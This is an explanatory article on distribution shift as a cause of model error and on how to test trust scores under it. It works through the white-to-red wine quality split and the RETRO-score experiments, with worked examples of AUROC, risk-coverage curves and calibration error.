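# Distribution shift as a cause of model error, and how to test trust scores under it

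## Distribution shift, model error and trust scores: the basic ideas

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a machine learning model's training data came from and the one it is tested or used on. It is a common reason why a model that did well in development does badly in use. One example is fitting a model of wine quality to white wines and then applying it to reds. A trust score is a number, computed without the true answer, that should be low when a particular prediction is likely to be wrong. Once a model is in use, the true answers usually arrive late or never, so a score that fell when shift made the model worse would be useful. Testing whether a given score does this requires experiments on data with known answers.

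### What held-out error covers

Supervised learning uses pairs of an input x (such as a photograph or a loan application) and an outcome y. A model that predicts a category is called a classifier, and one that predicts a number is called a regression model. Training adjusts the model until its predictions f(x) are close to the outcomes in the training set. A flexible enough model can reproduce its training set exactly and still predict poorly on other inputs, so developers hold back some pairs from training and measure the error on those.

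The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates the precision of that held-out error. For a fixed classifier, the error is an average of n zeros and ones, with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n), so 10,000 examples put it within one percentage point of the true error rate about 95% of the time. The calculation assumes that the held-out examples and the future ones come from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, even ten million examples only give a precise estimate for the wrong population. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, point out that even without shift, a model with a low average error can make large errors on particular types of input.

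The textbook's writers once advised a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Testing it on held-out samples from the same two groups would have confirmed the result, even though real patients with and without the disease would not have differed in those ways.

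### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how common each outcome is, and p(y|x) is how likely each outcome is for a given input.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian after dark, but the brightness and contrast of the images change.

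In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of prevention campaigns that make an infection rarer without changing the symptoms of those who catch it. This still causes errors in a model that predicts illness from symptoms. Suppose 90% of infected people cough and 10% of the others do. When 20% of the population is infected, 69% of those who cough are infected; when 2% is infected, about 16% are.

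Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). In credit scoring, a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy can cause it, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). Applicants with the same income and history then default at a different rate. Some writers use the term only when p(x) stays fixed, others also use it when both change, and most treat label shift as a separate kind although it also changes p(y|x). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learned model, since no training procedure can prepare a model for an arbitrary change in how inputs relate to labels.

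Shifts in real data rarely fit one definition. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that covariate shift and label shift alone are too narrow for common tasks, and analyses shifts in which one follows the other. The type of shift also depends on which variables were recorded. If local unemployment affects default but the lender never recorded it, a rise in unemployment changes p(y|x) for the inputs the lender does have. This is concept shift, although it would have been covariate shift if the dataset had included unemployment.

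Foundation models are large models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that even these models can make unacceptable errors under distribution shift.

### Other causes of error

Models also make errors on data from the training distribution. An underfitted model is too simple for the pattern, such as a straight line fitted to curved data. An overfitted model fits random variation in its training sample, such as a polynomial with enough terms to pass through every point. Some error also comes from noise. Two patients with identical readings may have different outcomes, because of chance or something missing from the record, and no function of the readings can predict both correctly.

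For a regression model and squared error, one line of algebra shows how these causes fit together. Let m(x) be the true average outcome at x. Then

expected squared error = average over p(x) of [ variance of y at x + (m(x) − f(x))² ]

The variance is the noise, and the squared gap between m and f is the model's misfit, whether from underfitting or overfitting. Covariate shift changes the weights p(x) but not m or the variance, so rare inputs where f differs from m may become common. If f matched m everywhere, covariate shift could raise the error only by moving the data to noisier inputs. Concept shift changes m, so f then differs from it even where the fit used to be good.

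The causes leave different traces when one compares errors across datasets:

| Cause | Training error | Held-out error, same distribution | Error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | high | high | usually high |
| Overfitting | low | high | usually high |
| Noise | high, unless the model also overfits | high | depends on the noise there |
| Harmful shift | low | low | high |

Underfitting and noise look alike in this table. Trying a more flexible model helps to distinguish them, because a drop in held-out error means the old model was underfitting. In practice, several causes act at once. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, divide a classifier's uncertainty in the same way, into distributional, model and data uncertainty, and argue that a good score has to account for all three. Their example of data uncertainty is a red-or-blue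 classifier given a purple input.

### Trust scores and their uses

The most familiar trust score is a classifier's own confidence, the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. Other scores use the training data. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduces the Trust Score, capitalized here to distinguish it from trust scores in general. It compares the input's distance to training examples of the predicted class with its distance to those of the nearest other class. The RETRO-score of de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, extends the idea to regression. Schulam and Saria instead estimate how much a prediction would change if the developer had fitted the model to a different sample from the same distribution.

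Trust scores have several uses. Jiang and colleagues mention showing them to users, passing doubtful decisions to a human operator and monitoring a deployed classifier for shift. A system can also abstain when the score falls below a threshold, as in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). Most cervical screening slides are negative, so Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, propose that a classifier clear the high-confidence cases and refer the rest to a cytopathologist. For a large retailer's sales forecasts, De Bie and colleagues suggest that when a case's score falls below a threshold, analysts look at a plot of it beside similar training examples.

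None of these scores measures correctness directly. De Bie and colleagues call a prediction trustworthy if it agrees with the training data, and correct if it agrees with the true answer. They hypothesize that trustworthy predictions are more accurate on the whole, and test this. A model may extrapolate well to an input unlike anything in training, in which case a correct prediction gets a low score. A prediction may also get a high score and be wrong, because the training data are a poor guide. Jiang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, that a prediction with a high Trust Score is likely to agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the input. No classifier can do better from the inputs alone, but even this one is often wrong where classes overlap heavily. Jiang and colleagues accept that their guarantee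 covers unreasonable predictions rather than wrong ones.

Concept shift is the clearest case in which a model's accuracy can change while its trust scores do not. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a case in which the images stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog" and vice versa. A trust score is computed from the input, the model and the training data, none of which has changed. Every score therefore stays the same, although every prediction that was correct is now wrong, and only new labels can reveal the errors.

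### Measures of how well a score works

For regression, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation between trust score and absolute error, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to −1 for a good score. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with errors of 1, 2 and 3 give exactly −1. The correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, so extreme cases affect it heavily. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with errors of 3, 2 and 1 are in exactly the wrong order, but adding one prediction with a score of 0 and an error of 30 brings the correlation to −0.97.

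For classifiers, suppose five predictions have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and those at 0.6 and 0.2 are wrong.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the score ranks the correct prediction higher in five of six such pairs, the AUROC is 0.83. An uninformative score would average 0.5.

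Average precision is the average of the shares of correct predictions from the top of the list down to each correct prediction. Here that is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92. For a long list in random order, average precision is close to the overall share of correct predictions, so it means little unless that share is also reported.

The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a system abstains on more predictions. Coverage is the fraction of predictions the system keeps, starting with the highest scores, and risk is the error rate among those. Keeping one, two, three, four or all five predictions gives risks of 0, 0, 33, 25 and 40%. Their average, about 0.20, is the area under the curve, and lower is better. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the ordering. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*,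 Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that the area gives disproportionate weight to confident mistakes. With a single error among five predictions, the area is 0.46 if the error has the top score and 0.04 if it has the bottom one, a ratio of more than eleven. Their alternative divides the number of errors kept by the total number of predictions, which reduces the ratio to five. In their benchmark, the change reordered the competing scores on five of six datasets, so the choice of measure can determine which score ranks first.

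Calibration error applies to scores meant as probabilities of being correct. To compute it, one groups predictions by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its predictions that were correct. In the example above, the two highest scores average 0.85 and both predictions were correct, a gap of 0.15. The other three scores average 0.40 and one of the three predictions was correct, a gap of 0.07. The calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which is 0.10. Halving all five scores would raise it to 0.31 but would not change the AUROC, the average precision or the risk-coverage curve, because those depend only on the order of the scores.

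Albzour and Lam found that averaging two models' probabilities roughly halved the area under the risk-coverage curve compared with the better single model, from 0.0045 to 0.0022 (lower is better), but raised calibration error from 0.0247 to 0.0339. The ensemble also missed more abnormal cells, 14 compared with 10. The study was small, with 917 images from one dataset, and did not test distribution shift, but the area fell in all five cross-validation rounds.

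### The ranking test and the level test

A ranking test measures whether lower scores go with larger errors within a single test set, using a metric such as correlation, average precision or AUROC. A level test compares an in-distribution set (from the same distribution as the training data) with a shifted set on which the model does worse. It measures whether scores are lower overall on the shifted set, for example by comparing the average score or the share of scores above a fixed threshold.

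A score can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% in-distribution and 30% on shifted data, and its score averages 0.8 on both sets but ranks every error below every correct prediction. A monitoring system that watches the average would raise no alarm, and a threshold that let through almost no errors before the shift may let through many after it. If the score instead dropped to about 0.3 for every shifted input, right or wrong, the system would raise an alarm, but a reviewer with time to check 50 cases out of 1,000 would do no better using the score than picking cases at random.

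## Trained on white wines, tested on red: where the errors come from

The wine data come from *Modeling wine preferences by data mining from physicochemical properties* (Cortez, Cerdeira and colleagues, 2009). They cover 4,898 white and 1,599 red samples of vinho verde, a wine from northwest Portugal, tested by the region's official certification body between May 2004 and February 2007. Each sample has 11 laboratory measurements, such as alcohol, sugar and acidity. At least three assessors also tasted each sample blind and graded it from 0 (very bad) to 10 (excellent). The median grade is the quality score that a model has to predict.

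About 82% of the reds and 75% of the whites have a grade of 5 or 6, and none has a grade below 3 or above 9. The counts at each grade give an average of about 5.6 for reds and 5.9 for whites, and a variance of about 0.65 for reds and 0.78 for whites. Each variance is also the mean squared error of a model that predicts its type's average grade for every wine of that type, so it gives a scale for judging the errors below.

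The grades are noisy because tasters' judgments are partly subjective and the measurements leave out things that affect taste. The dataset omits grape variety, brand and price for privacy and logistical reasons, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wine Quality* page, where most researchers now get the data.

### How the colors differ

Cortez and colleagues report these averages and ranges:

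| Measurement | White mean | Red mean | White range | Red range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sulfur dioxide (mg/dm³) | 138 | 46 | 9–440 | 6–289 |
| Free sulfur dioxide (mg/dm³) | 35 | 14 | 2–289 | 1–72 |
| Residual sugar (g/dm³) | 6.4 | 2.5 | 0.6–65.8 | 0.9–15.5 |
| Fixed acidity (g/dm³) | 6.9 | 8.3 | 3.8–14.2 | 4.6–15.9 |
| Volatile acidity (g/dm³) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1–1.1 | 0.1–1.6 |
| Citric acid (g/dm³) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0–1.7 | 0.0–1.0 |
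| Chlorides (g/dm³) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.35 | 0.01–0.61 |
| Sulphates (g/dm³) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2–1.1 | 0.3–2.0 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.987–1.039 | 0.990–1.004 |
| pH | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.7–3.8 | 2.7–4.0 |
| Alcohol (% by volume) | 10.4 | 10.4 | 8.0–14.2 | 8.4–14.9 |

The average white has three times as much total sulfur dioxide (a preservative) as the average red, and two and a half times as much sugar. Reds have more volatile acidity, which comes mainly from the acid in vinegar, and more sulphates. Average alcohol is the same in both.

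The ranges of the inputs also differ. Sulphates reach 2.0 g/dm³ in reds but only 1.1 in whites, so a model fitted to whites has to extrapolate for some reds. This may matter a lot, because sulphates were the most important input for both colors in Cortez and colleagues' best model. They measured an input's importance by moving it from low to high, with the other inputs held at their averages, and recording how much the predicted grade varied. A model fitted to reds has to extrapolate much further in sugar, which reaches 15.5 g/dm³ in reds and 65.8 in whites.

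The relation between measurements and grade may differ too. Cortez and colleagues modeled red and white wines separately because the two taste quite different. They found that citric acid and residual sugar mattered more in whites, which they attribute to the balance between freshness and sweetness that drinkers value in white wine.

But the importance rankings are weak evidence that the relation differs between the colors. Cortez and colleagues varied each input in proportion to its spread within one color. Sugar varies far more among whites, so it could look more important in whites even if a gram of it had the same effect on the grade in both colors. There is also evidence that the two relations have something in common. *Transfer Learning for Kernel-based Regression* (2023) allows the relation to differ by color, and reports that adding the white-wine data significantly improved predictions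 of red-wine quality.

### Splitting the error in two

Suppose a developer fits a model f to white wines and tests it on reds. Let m_W(x) be the true average grade of white wines with measurements x, and v_W(x) the variance of their grades. Let m_R(x) and v_R(x) be the same quantities for reds. The mean squared error on reds is then A + B, where

A = average over red inputs of [ v_W(x) + (m_W(x) − f(x))² ]

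B = average over red inputs of [ v_R(x) − v_W(x) + (m_R(x) − f(x))² − (m_W(x) − f(x))² ]

A is the error the model would make on the red inputs if the white-wine relation also held there. B is the change in error that comes from the red relation being different. Adding the two cancels every white-wine term and leaves the actual error on reds. If the shift were pure covariate shift, B would be zero. B can be negative, either because red grades are less noisy than white ones or because the red relation is closer to the model's predictions.

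Here is an example with one input, total sulfur dioxide. The two averages of 138 and 46 mg are real and the other numbers are invented. Suppose that within each color, every extra milligram lowers the grade by 0.005, and that the average wine of each color deserves a 5.8. A model fitted to whites learns

f(s) = 5.8 − 0.005 × (s − 138)

For a red with 46 mg, the model predicts 6.26 when the true average is 5.80, and for a red with 100 mg, it predicts 5.99 when the true average is 5.53. The prediction is 0.46 too high for every red, which is the 92 mg gap between the colors times the coefficient of 0.005. If the noise has a variance of 0.5 in both colors, the error is 0.5 on whites and 0.5 + 0.46² = 0.71 on reds. The model matches the white relation exactly, so A is 0.5 and the remaining 0.21 is all in B.

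The same error can occur when the relation between sulfur dioxide and average grade is the same for both colors. Suppose the average grade peaks at 6.03 for wines with 92 mg of sulfur dioxide and falls by 0.005 for each milligram above or below that. If all the whites in the training set have more than 92 mg, the model learns the same line as before and again fits them perfectly. For a red with 46 mg, it still predicts 6.26, and the true average is still 5.80. Since the relation is the same for reds and whites, B is zero and the whole error for that wine is in A.

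White wines with about 46 mg would let us distinguish the two cases. More generally, if some whites resemble the reds, we can estimate A by weighting each held-out white wine's squared error by p_R(x)/p_W(x), which is how common its measurements are among reds divided by how common they are among whites. Subtracting this estimate from the actual error on reds gives B. Without such whites, we can't learn m_W at the red inputs from any amount of white-wine data, so the size of A has to be assumed.

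The ranges in the table overlap for every measurement, but the method needs whites that resemble reds in all 11 measurements at once. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) argues that the two colors probably differ too much in chemistry for the usual covariate shift assumptions to hold. For an experiment that trained on reds and tested on whites, Gupta and Rothenhäusler added 1, 5 or 10% of the white wines to the training set so that it would cover the test data (*The s-value*, 2021). They expect transfer to be very challenging without such coverage.

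Gupta and Rothenhäusler's results also suggest that a straight line fits the wine data poorly, which would increase A. They asked how much a linear model's coefficients could change if the distribution of one input changed and the distribution of everything else given that input stayed the same. Such a change doesn't affect the average grade at any given set of measurements, so if the true relation were linear, the coefficients would stay the same. They found that the coefficient of density was unstable when total sulfur dioxide, volatile acidity, sulphates or alcohol shifted. However, their training set mixed red and white wines. Shifting sulfur dioxide upward in a mixed set also raises the share of whites, so some of the instability may come from differences between the colors.

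Regularization, which pulls a model's coefficients toward zero to reduce overfitting, may also contribute to A. *Single Point Transductive Prediction* (Tripuraneni and Mackey, 2020) proves that, even when the true relation is linear and does not change, ridge regression (a regularized linear model) tuned for the training distribution can make much larger errors than ordinary least squares at some test inputs. This is unlikely to matter much for the white wines, because there are thousands of samples and only 11 inputs. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the paper's formula for the best amount of regularization would shrink the coefficients by less than 1%.

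### Measured error between the colors

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2023) measured the error in both directions, white to red and red to white, in *Deep into The Domain Shift*. Their paper is about domain adaptation, which adjusts a model using unlabeled data from the new distribution, but they also tested a neural network without adaptation. It had two hidden layers of eight units each, and they ran it 100 times in each direction.

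The reported R² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the variance of the test outcomes. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and predicting the test set's average every time gives 0. The plain network had an R² of 0.131 when trained on white wines and tested on red, and 0.067 when trained on red and tested on white. Both are low, but the white-to-red model did learn something useful, since predicting the average white grade for every red would give an R² of about −0.09.

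Ma and colleagues do not report a network trained and tested on the same color. The closest baseline is a linear model in *Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets* (2025), trained on 80% of the wines of one color and tested on the remaining 20%. With the grades rescaled to a variance of 1, its mean squared error was 0.65 for reds and 0.74 for whites, or an R² of about 0.35 and 0.26. A linear model is a reasonable substitute for such a small network because linear regression and small neural networks had almost the same mean absolute error in Cortez and colleagues' tests. Linear regression's error was 0.50 for reds and 0.59 for whites, and the networks' was 0.51 and 0.58.

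The table below converts these results to mean squared error in grades, using the variances of 0.65 and 0.78.

| Test wines | R², trained on same color | R², trained on other color | Squared error, same color | Squared error, other color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Training on the other color adds about 0.15 to the squared error in both directions. R² is lower from red to white because white grades are harder to predict, even for a model trained on whites, and not because reds are worse training data.

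Ma and colleagues also give root mean squared errors of 0.125 and 0.143. These are consistent with grades rescaled so that the range from 3 to 9 becomes 0 to 1, which would explain why they are so small for a scale of 0 to 10. Multiplying by six converts them to 0.75 and 0.86 of a grade, which matches the table.

The table also shows a problem with using this split to test trust scores, which is that a model trained on whites has about the same squared error on reds (0.57) as on other whites (0.58). It does worse on reds than a model trained on reds would. The two figures come from different models in different papers, so the difference of 0.01 means nothing, but there is no sign of a large increase in error. The likely reason is that red grades vary less and are easier to predict, which offsets the harm from the shift.

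A researcher should therefore check that the model's error is larger on reds before running a level test on the white-to-red split. This check is also needed for de Bie and colleagues' test of the RETRO-score. The red-to-white direction is safer because the error rises from about 0.42 to 0.73, although much of that rise occurs because whites are harder to predict.

These averages don't show how much of the extra error belongs to A and how much to B. A constant error of 0.38 of a grade on every red would explain all of the extra squared error, as in the sulfur dioxide example, but so would larger errors in both directions that average to zero. Reporting the average of prediction minus grade, with its sign, would distinguish between these possibilities.

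Ma and colleagues' adaptation method penalizes differences between red and white wines in the network's internal features, without using any grades from the target color. Matching the distribution of each feature separately raised R² to 0.181 on reds and 0.158 on whites at the best setting. Matching only the dependence between features made almost no difference. Matching both gave the best results, 0.201 and 0.177, still well below the same-color baselines.

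The adaptation results show that aligning the inputs reduces the error, but not whether the error it removes came from the shift in inputs or from the new relation. The method never learned the new relation, but it could still have removed error that the relation caused. In the first sulfur dioxide case, subtracting each color's average from its measurements would remove the constant error of 0.46 completely, even though a different relation caused it.

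### Repeated rows

Repeated rows in a dataset can make in-distribution results look too good. If one copy of a row lands in the training set and another in the test set, a flexible model can memorize the grade. Suppose 20% of the white test wines have a copy in the training set, and the model has a squared error of zero on those and 0.5 on the rest. Its measured error on whites is 0.4. If its error on reds is also 0.5, the shift appears to have raised the error by 0.1, although the model predicts reds as well as it predicts new whites.

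Some rows could be identical even though Cortez and colleagues describe each one as a distinct wine sample, because a producer could submit several batches of the same wine and get the same readings and grade. The public data do not name producers, so a researcher cannot put all of one producer's wines on the same side of a split. Neither Cortez and colleagues nor the UCI Machine Learning Repository reports how many rows are identical, so the size of their effect is uncertain.

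One of Cortez and colleagues' results is consistent with memorization. Their best model was a support vector machine, which can follow individual training points much more closely than a linear model can. On white wines, it came within 0.25 of the true grade 50.3% of the time, compared with 25.6% for linear regression and 26.5% for the neural network. Its advantage almost disappeared when predictions only had to be within a full grade, where the rates were 86.8%, 84.3% and 84.7% respectively. Memorizing repeated rows would produce this pattern of many near-exact predictions and little improvement elsewhere. Cortez and colleagues explain the result differently, saying that support vector machines are less sensitive to outliers because they penalize large errors less heavily. Deleting repeated rows and refitting the models would test both explanations.

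*Wine Quality Prediction with Ensemble Trees* (2025) sets aside 20% of each color for testing and does all its scaling and tuning on the remaining 80%. This keeps the test set out of those steps, but a random split can still put identical wines in both the training and test sets.

The linear baseline in the previous table has only 11 coefficients and was trained on more than a thousand wines, so it cannot memorize individual rows, and copies would barely change its error. The gap between 0.35 and 0.13 on reds is therefore unlikely to be caused by repeated rows. Repeated rows would be a more likely explanation for a gap measured with a support vector machine or a large ensemble of trees.

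### Different versions of the wine split

Researchers use the same wines for quite different experiments. *Density-Regression* (2024), which proposes an uncertainty estimate based on how common an input is in the training data, goes from red to white. So do several others:

| Source | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | all of one color | the other color, in both directions |
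| *Density-Regression* | reds | held-out reds, and whites |
| *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* | 1,500 reds | all whites |
| Gupta and Rothenhäusler | all reds plus 1, 5 or 10% of whites | the remaining whites |
| *Transfer Learning for Kernel-based Regression* | whites, plus reds with known grades | reds |

Two papers' results for "wine quality" are not comparable if only one of them trained on graded wines of the test color. A model trained only on whites cannot learn directly how the features of reds relate to their grades, as a model trained on graded reds can. Adding 10% of the whites to the reds gives a training set of about 490 whites and 1,599 reds, so almost a quarter of the training wines are the same color as the test wines.

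The papers also measure error differently. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* reports the loss on all white wines and on the worst-performing subgroups, and a worst-case loss will usually be higher than the averages in other papers. Gupta and Rothenhäusler's main wine results concern errors in estimated coefficients rather than in predicted grades. A researcher could also choose another column, such as acidity, as the outcome, and the result would not show how well a model predicts taste.

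Small differences in the data can also go unnoticed. Ma and colleagues list 4,598 white wines, 300 fewer than Cortez and colleagues, and do not explain the difference. For wine results to be comparable, papers need to state the direction of the split, the outcome and its scale, the number of wines of each color in training, and whether repeated rows were removed.

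## The RETRO-score on the wine split and twelve other datasets

De Bie and colleagues tested the RETRO-score on the white-to-red wine split and on 12 other datasets. In all 117 experiments, lower scores tended to go with larger errors, but the relation was weaker on wine than on average.

Like the Trust Score, the RETRO-score relies on the idea that similar inputs should get similar predictions. It needs only the model's predictions and training data, so it works with any regression model whose inputs and outcomes are numbers.

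### How to compute the score

1. Run the model on its own training data and drop the 10% of cases with the largest absolute errors. The remaining cases are the reference set.
2. If the data have more than 15 features, train a separate neural network to predict the outcome, and replace the features with the 10 values in its second-to-last layer.
3. Find the K reference cases nearest to the new input by Euclidean distance.
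4. Let d1 be the mean distance to those K cases.
5. Let d2 be the absolute gap between the model's prediction and the mean outcome of those K cases.
6. Compute R = −(β · d1 + (1 − β) · d2). The default for β is 0.5, and a score closer to zero means a more trustworthy prediction.
7. If desired, rescale R to run from 0 to 1 over the range of scores in the training data, and clip anything outside that range.

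The first step removes training cases from regions where the model predicts badly despite having training data there. A new input from such a region is then farther from its neighbors, which raises d1 and lowers the score.

The method includes the second step because nearest-neighbor methods work poorly with many features. De Bie and colleagues found that the network worked better than standard ways of compressing data, perhaps because it keeps what matters most for predicting the outcome. This could be a weakness under shift, because the network may discard a feature that made no difference to the outcome in the training data, and a later change in that feature would then not affect d1.

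In this example with invented numbers, K is 3 and a model trained on white wines uses two measurements, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the training wines.

| | White wine | Red wine |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the three nearest whites | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 |
| d1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Grades of those whites | 5, 6, 7 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Mean grade | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Model's prediction | 6.1 | 6.5 |
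| d2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| R | −0.065 | −0.375 |

The red gets a lower score because it is further from its neighbors and because the model's prediction differs more from their grades. R is −0.375 regardless of the grade the tasters gave the red.

The optional rescaling can destroy information about shifted data. If scores in the training data run from −0.30 to −0.01, the white's score becomes 0.81. The red's score is below that range, so it becomes 0, as would the score of a much stranger red with an R of −0.9. If every red falls below −0.30, they all tie at 0 and cannot be ranked. A ranking test should therefore use R before rescaling.

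### The 117 experiments

De Bie and colleagues used 13 datasets, with between 4 and 100 features, and fitted nine models to each. They chose the models and data so that errors should come mainly from one of three causes:

- **Distribution shift:** linear regression, support vector regression, a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest (an average of many trees).
- **Overfitting:** a decision tree and a Gaussian process, which predicts by weighting training outcomes according to how similar their inputs are to the new one.
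- **Underfitting:** a decision tree with a single split, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 units that they trained for only three iterations.

Three datasets (wine quality, store sales and car fuel use) had a natural shift, which comes from a real division of the data. For the other ten, the researchers induced a shift by adding noise to the most important 30% of features. The noise was centered on each feature's maximum, so if a feature runs from 0 to 10 in training, a test value of 4 becomes roughly 14.

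The Pearson correlation between the score and the absolute error was negative in all 117 experiments and averaged −0.561. The experiments aren't independent, because each dataset was used in nine of them. But even if we count each dataset only once, 13 negative results out of 13 would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times, so there is good evidence that higher scores usually go with smaller errors.

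The number of features had no clear effect, and neither did the cause of error. The 65 experiments with shift average about −0.52 and the other 52 about −0.61, but the overfitted Gaussian process accounts for this difference. Without it, the second average is also about −0.52.

### Results on wine

These are the correlations for the five models under shift:

| Model | Wine | Average over all 13 datasets |
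|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.163 | −0.627 |
| Support vector regression | −0.289 | −0.524 |
| Neural network | −0.512 | −0.614 |
| Decision tree | −0.483 | about −0.41 (both tree models together) |
| Random forest | −0.234 | about −0.41 (both tree models together) |

The wine correlations average −0.34, much weaker than the −0.52 for shift in general. They also vary a lot between models. If the test included all 1,599 red wines, sampling error would be only about ±0.05, too small to explain the gap between linear regression and the neural network.

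Noise in the grades probably explains part of the weakness. By the estimates in the previous section, about three-quarters of the squared error on reds would remain without any shift, and much of that probably comes from noise. De Bie and colleagues designed the score to detect errors that a better model could avoid, and they expected it to miss errors caused by noise.

A constant error would also weaken the correlation. In the invented sulfur dioxide example, a linear model overestimates the average grade of every red by 0.46. Some reds are further from the whites than others, so their trust scores differ, but their errors differ only because of noise. The correlation would be near zero even though the shift made every prediction worse. This may be why linear regression has the weakest result on wine despite having the strongest average of the five models.

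It is less clear why the neural network and the decision tree did so much better. Their errors may have varied more from one red wine to another, which would give the score more variation to detect. Comparing the spread of each model's errors on red wines would test this.

### What a correlation of −0.5 lets a user do

With a correlation of −0.5, a straight line fitted to the score explains 25% of the variance in absolute error. The standard deviation of the residuals is only 13% smaller than that of the absolute error itself, so the score gives a poor estimate of how large a particular error is.

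The RETRO-score is more useful for deciding which predictions to check. The following estimates assume that scores and absolute errors follow a bivariate normal distribution, which is only roughly true. Of two predictions, the one with the lower score has the larger error two times out of three. Checking the 10% of predictions with the lowest scores catches about 32% of the largest tenth of errors, compared with 10% for a random selection.

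For linear regression on wine, where the correlation is −0.163, the same calculation implies that the score orders 55% of pairs correctly and catches about 16% of the worst errors. This is better than chance, but a user might not notice the difference.

A score can't realistically reach a correlation of −1, because luck affects the size of each error. Suppose errors at each input are normally distributed around zero, and their standard deviation varies across inputs with a spread equal to half its mean. The best possible score would equal minus that standard deviation at every input, but its correlation with absolute error would still be only −0.51. So a correlation of −0.5 could be close to the best possible on one dataset and poor on another.

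### Natural and induced shift

The score did slightly better under induced shift than under natural shift, but the average hides a large difference between linear regression and the other models:

| | Natural shift (3 datasets) | Induced shift (10 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| Linear regression only | about −0.27 | about −0.74 |
| The other four models | −0.53 | −0.48 |

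When linear regression is excluded, natural shift gives the stronger correlations. Wine also accounts for the overall gap, since the other two datasets with natural shift average about −0.54, almost the same as the ten with induced shift. With only three natural datasets, there is no good reason to think the score generally works better on one kind of shift.

The linear regression result partly reflects the method of inducing shift. Suppose an outcome is exactly 0.3 times a feature that runs from 0 to 10 in training, and a linear model has learned this. A test case has a true feature value of 4 and an outcome of 1.2. If noise of 10 moves the feature to 14, the model predicts 4.2, an error of 3.0. The nearest training cases have feature values close to 10 and outcomes near 3.0, so d1 is about 4, d2 is about 1.2 and R is about −2.6. If the noise is 16 instead, the model predicts 6.0, an error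 of 4.8, and d1 is about 10, d2 is about 3.0 and R is about −6.5.

Adding noise increases the error, d1 and d2 together, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. In a real shift, the three don't have to rise together. A red wine can be chemically far from every white and still get an accurate prediction, or be close to many whites and get an inaccurate one.

Induced noise also changes the relation between input and outcome, so it isn't pure covariate shift. The altered case has a feature value of 14 but the outcome that belongs to a value of 4. This resembles a faulty sensor more than a new population. The RETRO-score may be good at catching faulty sensors, which would be valuable, but ten of the 13 datasets test for this kind of fault and only three test a model on a different population.

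### Decision trees and Gaussian processes

The four tree-based models average about −0.43 across the three causes of error, weaker than any other type of model in the experiments. De Bie and colleagues attribute this to d2. A tree can only predict values based on outcomes in its training data, so its predictions never become extreme, d2 stays fairly small, and the score depends mostly on d1.

The previous example shows why d1 alone may do badly here. A detailed tree predicts about 3.0 for 10, 14 and 20. At both 14 and 20, its error is 1.8 and d2 is close to zero. But d1 rises from about 4 at 14 to about 10 at 20, so the score falls sharply while the error stays the same.

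The explanation fits the underfitted tree less well. With one split, this tree can make only two different predictions, and either could be far from the mean outcome of a case's neighbors. Reporting the correlations of d1 and d2 separately would show which one fails for each model.

The overfitted Gaussian process had the strongest result, with an average of −0.899, probably because such a model reproduces its training points but returns to a fixed value, often zero, between them. Suppose it predicts 0 for two new cases. One has an outcome of 50 and neighbors that average 47, and the other has an outcome of 10 and neighbors that average 12. The errors are 50 and 10, and d2 is 47 and 12, so d2 is almost a direct measure of the error here.

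d2 measures how far the model's prediction is from the mean outcome of the nearest neighbors. If that mean is an accurate prediction and the model's is not, d2 will be close to the model's error. The underfitted neural network, with an average of −0.682, fits this pattern. But a user would then do better to use the neighbors' mean as the prediction. A trust score is most useful when the model is more accurate than the neighbors' mean. Under shift, that mean may be wrong as well, because the nearest neighbors are far away.

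### Gaps in the design

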